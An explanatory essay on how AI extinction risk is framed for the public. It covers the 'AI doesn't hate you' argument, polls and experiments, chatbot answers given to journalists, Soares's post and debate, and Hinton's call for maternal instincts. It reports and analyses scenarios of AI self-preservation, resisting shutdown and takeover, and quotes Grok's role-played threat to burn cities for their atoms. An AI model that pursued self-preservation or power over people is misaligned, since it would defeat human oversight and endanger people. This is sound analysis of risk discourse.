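In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, published a report on how stories portray AI, written with researchers at Cambridge. According to the report, English-language stories tend toward extremes of hope or dread and usually give the AI a humanlike body. Two of those researchers, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, later sorted the hopes and fears in about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into pairs. They paired the hope that intelligent machines will give their owners power over others with the fear that the machines will rise up against those owners. The machines in such stories are servants with a reason for resentment, which the argument from indifference does not require.

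Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan also surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom, and about a quarter of them explained AI in terms of robots. Even so, when YouGov polled more than 20,000 American adults in April 2023, 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. YouGov did not ask why an AI would do this, so people who feared a hostile machine and people who feared an indifferent one could have given the same answer.

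In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms to society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's other harms, at least right after people have read a headline.

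None of these studies compares a hateful AI with an indifferent one, so claims that the indifferent version persuades people better are guesswork. A direct test would give two groups the same account of an AI that wipes out humanity, changing only whether it hated people or wanted their land. Both groups would rate how likely the story seemed and, separately, how alarming it was, because readers might well find the indifferent AI more believable but less frightening.

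Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied people's reasons rather than how worried they were. Their subjects were guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them scientists or company founders, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. The researchers used several language models to break the interviews into conclusions and the premises behind them, and two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When the researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers, 82 percent of the pairs contradicted each other. The figure was 37 percent for conclusions about jobs and 26 percent for conclusions about human relationships.

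The guests' disagreements about extinction were mainly over causes and forecasts. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what present systems can do. They differ on how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Telling them that the AI would not hate anyone would not resolve their disagreement, because it isn't about hostility.

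"The AI doesn't hate you" might do more for people who have never heard the argument and assume that the AI must be angry. But Koçak and colleagues found that about three quarters of the conclusions in their interviews, on all topics, rested on at least one unstated premise. "The AI doesn't hate you" also leaves the listener to work out that the AI would want everything it could get and that people could not stop it.

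### "Not because it hates us"

The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several journalists asked a chatbot how this might happen.

ChatGPT told a columnist for the Cyprus Mail (2026) that the first thing to clear away was "the science-fiction version". It said it had no desires, survival instinct or private agenda. It then gave the argument from indifference, that a future system could harm people without hating them if its objective did not adequately represent their interests.

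A writer for PJ Media got similar answers from two chatbots. ChatGPT wrote that an AI might harm people "not because it hates us" but because they were in its way, and Gemini wrote that a machine could be much smarter than people and entirely indifferent to whether they survived. Every assistant the writer consulted mentioned instrumental convergence. Their agreement does not independently support the theory, since the chatbots learned it from the people who developed it.

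The same article reports that a user of X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, whether AIs would kill everyone. Grok said no. When the user told it to argue against its own answer and be "super harsh", it called humans "inefficient, emotional parasites" and promised to burn cities for their atoms. Apart from the insults, this is the usual argument about resources, and Grok even described extinction as the optimal path. Grok changed its tone to suit the request, so the harsh answer is no better evidence of Grok's goals than the polite one.

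The PJ Media writer compared Grok's outburst to *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* and an episode of *Star Trek* about a space probe called Nomad. Nomad is an odd example of a hostile machine because it bears no grudge. Its makers sent it to look for new life, but an accident in space combined its mission with that of an alien probe built to sterilize soil samples, and afterwards it destroys any life it judges imperfect. The episode aired in 1967, the same year Ellison published his story of a hateful computer, and in it Nomad kills billions of people because of a mistake in its goal.

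Journalists also repeat the image of the anthill. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a crew finds an anthill where it plans to build a skyscraper and kicks it over without hesitating. In the article's next example, people tell an AI to do whatever is necessary to end war, and it ends humanity, since there can be no war without people. The deaths in this example are the AI's method rather than a side effect, but they still don't require hatred, because people told the AI to end war without telling it to keep them alive.

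To show how a superintelligence might dispose of people inadvertently, Stock asks how much anyone worries about a hornet nest they have destroyed. But people usually destroy hornet nests because hornets sting, so his example is one of pre-emption. The difference matters because people could try to reassure an AI that feared them, but being harmless would not help them if they were merely in the way.

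Cashmore makes the most general objection to the popular picture. He thinks people imagine machines rising up because they wrongly attribute human emotions and drives to them. But he does not conclude that machines are safe, because on Darwin's theory living things survive without having to consciously want to. A system that changed its own code and competed for resources could therefore acquire a tendency to preserve itself without feeling anything.

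Unlike Russell's coffee robot, which works out that it must stay switched on, Cashmore's system might preserve itself without any reasoning. If programs copy themselves with small changes, and those that are harder to delete leave more copies, then later programs will be hard to delete. Pinker's reassurance was that evolution gave humans their drives, whereas engineers design machines. That reassurance would not apply to Cashmore's hypothetical system, because selection would have shaped it too.

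### What the framing answers and what it leaves out

People who dismiss the risk of extinction often do so by mentioning a film. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examine a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, and note that he ties worries about technology to Frankenstein and the Terminator. The argument from indifference is a fair reply to that, and one sentence is enough to explain that the fear doesn't depend on a belief in angry robots.

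Other critics understand the argument from indifference and remain unconvinced. The journalist Mark O'Connell spent months with people who feared AI while researching a book, and he correctly explains that they expected catastrophe if an AI's aims left out human welfare. He "didn't buy it", and thought their way of reasoning, taken to extremes, could become a kind of madness (O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*). Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that AI companies have profited from a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and that journalists defer to their staff as if building the technology made them the best judges of its future. Replacing hostility with indifference does not answer this criticism, because the story is still about an immensely powerful intelligent machine.

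The writer for The American Conservative understands the anthill analogy but is "not convinced (yet)." He grew up with drills for nuclear war, followed by warnings of nuclear winter and climate collapse, and he wants scientists to be much more specific about why they are afraid. The analogy explains why an AI might wipe out humanity without hating it, but he is asking for evidence that such an AI is coming.

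A warning that mentions only an AI's lack of hatred may also give people false comfort. In ordinary life, a neutral country stays out of the war and an indifferent neighbour causes no trouble. Most indifferent things are harmless because they are weak or want little, and the warning doesn't explain that a powerful AI that wants a lot could be different. The Cyprus Mail ran its column under a headline in which the AI says it cannot destroy humanity. ChatGPT had based that partly on having no wish to do so, which is irrelevant if the danger doesn't depend on such a wish. Its better reasons were about power, namely that it cannot act in the world unless someone gives it the means and cannot stop people from switching it off.

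Oldenburg and Papyshev worry about the opposite effect. They compare Andreessen's manifesto, a text from a group that studies AI's present harms, and a text in which MIRI says a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". They argue that all three camps treat the future as more or less settled, which narrows the policies that governments consider. This is only half right about MIRI, which is nearly certain about what would happen after someone built a superintelligence but campaigns for an international halt because it thinks people can still decide not to build one. A reader who remembers only the prediction could easily become fatalistic. The researchers studied one text per camp and did not measure its effect on readers, so it is unknown how many people react that way.

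The framing also takes attention away from people who do want to cause harm. Leahy told Greenberg about Twitter users who were already instructing AI agents to kill as many people as possible, though he did not think them capable of much. An AI that obeyed such a person could carry out a hateful plan without hating anyone, so knowing that machines have no malice of their own would help very little in that case.

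### Does "we will all die" mislead?

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* for people who wonder why a powerful AI would not leave them alone. One commenter thought that he and Yudkowsky risked deceiving people in how they talk about the subject. Most people, in the commenter's view, care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies, while Soares cares a great deal about the galaxies. The commenter argued that if an AI might well take the galaxies and leave people alive in a small corner, then saying that everyone will almost certainly die would frighten listeners into backing a cause they might not otherwise support.

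The commenter asked Soares to check a claim that was useful to him as strictly as he would check an inconvenient one, but did not accuse him of lying. Similarly, climate campaigners should not say that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone, even if saying so would help cut emissions.

Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said the post answered only the question of what an indifferent AI would do, and he added a note at the top to make that clear. More broadly, he could see no plausible future in which humanity avoided something he would call death in the ordinary sense. He allowed that aliens might one day restore the dead, but did not think he had to mention this whenever he warned of a lethal danger, since people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about ordinary dangers. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant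 that people would survive with primitive technology, confined to the solar system, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also doubted that most people, after reflection, would care mainly about themselves and their families.

The commenter accepted the clarification and said the remaining disagreement was about the facts. The commenter thought the disagreement still mattered because parts of the post reply to people who think an AI would spare humanity if doing so took few resources, and on their view even a small reason to spare people could be enough.

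Soares appears fairly sincere, but saying "AI will kill us all" can still mislead because it leaves out a condition. Even Greenblatt largely accepts that an AI that gave us no weight, and that we could not stop, would probably kill us. The shorter claim also implies that such an AI is coming and that nothing else would give it a reason to spare anyone. Listeners who hear only that claim cannot tell which part is widely agreed and which part Soares's own colleagues dispute.

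Even some people who follow the subject closely share this confusion. Another participant in the thread had believed that nearly everyone in the field expected an unaligned AI to kill all of humanity, and was surprised to learn otherwise. This reader then asked what "P(doom)", the field's shorthand for the probability of disaster, measured. It could be the chance of an unaligned AI, of everyone's death, or of any very bad outcome.

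Others disagreed about whether the question of literal death deserved so much effort. One participant thought it worth finding ever simpler explanations for newcomers who knew only that Elon Musk was worried about AI. Greenblatt hoped that nobody's concern depended on the answer, because a takeover would be terrible whether or not it killed everyone. A third person suspected that newcomers have more trouble believing that any AI could acquire such power over the physical world. That doubt is about condition 3, so explaining the AI's motives will not remove it.

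### Hinton's appeal for maternal instincts

If an indifferent superintelligence would be deadly, preventing it from hating people is not enough. Hinton drew this conclusion at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He expects any capable AI to try to stay in existence and gain more control, and he doubts that people could keep an AI submissive once it was much smarter than them. The only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby. He therefore wants developers to give AIs something like maternal instincts, so that they care about people even after becoming far more powerful. He admitted he did not know how to do this technically.

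In the inequality *w* + *b* > *c*, Hinton is asking for a very large *w*. Care that strong, unlike slight care, could protect people even while they were a danger to the AI. A mother also would not exchange her child for a happier or better-behaved one, whereas Soares fears that an AI with a vaguer fondness for humans would replace them with an improved version. Real maternal attachment would meet his objection if developers could produce it. He would reply that producing it is the alignment problem itself, and Hinton has no method for doing so.

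Cashmore warns against assuming that machines already have human drives. Hinton also describes a machine in terms of a human drive, but he assumes that machines don't have such drives, or at least not dependably, and wants developers to build one in. LeCun responded that he had long proposed something similar, which was to make it impossible for an AI to act outside certain built-in limits, chiefly obedience to humans and empathy. He observed that evolution gave many animals a drive to protect their young, and that as a side effect some of them also care for the young of other species.

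The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing of AI as a mother and humanity as her baby, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby is safe with a good mother but makes none of the important decisions, and humanity, unlike a baby, might never become independent. A superintelligence could let people survive, which was Hinton's concern, without giving them the say in their own lives that Li wanted to protect.
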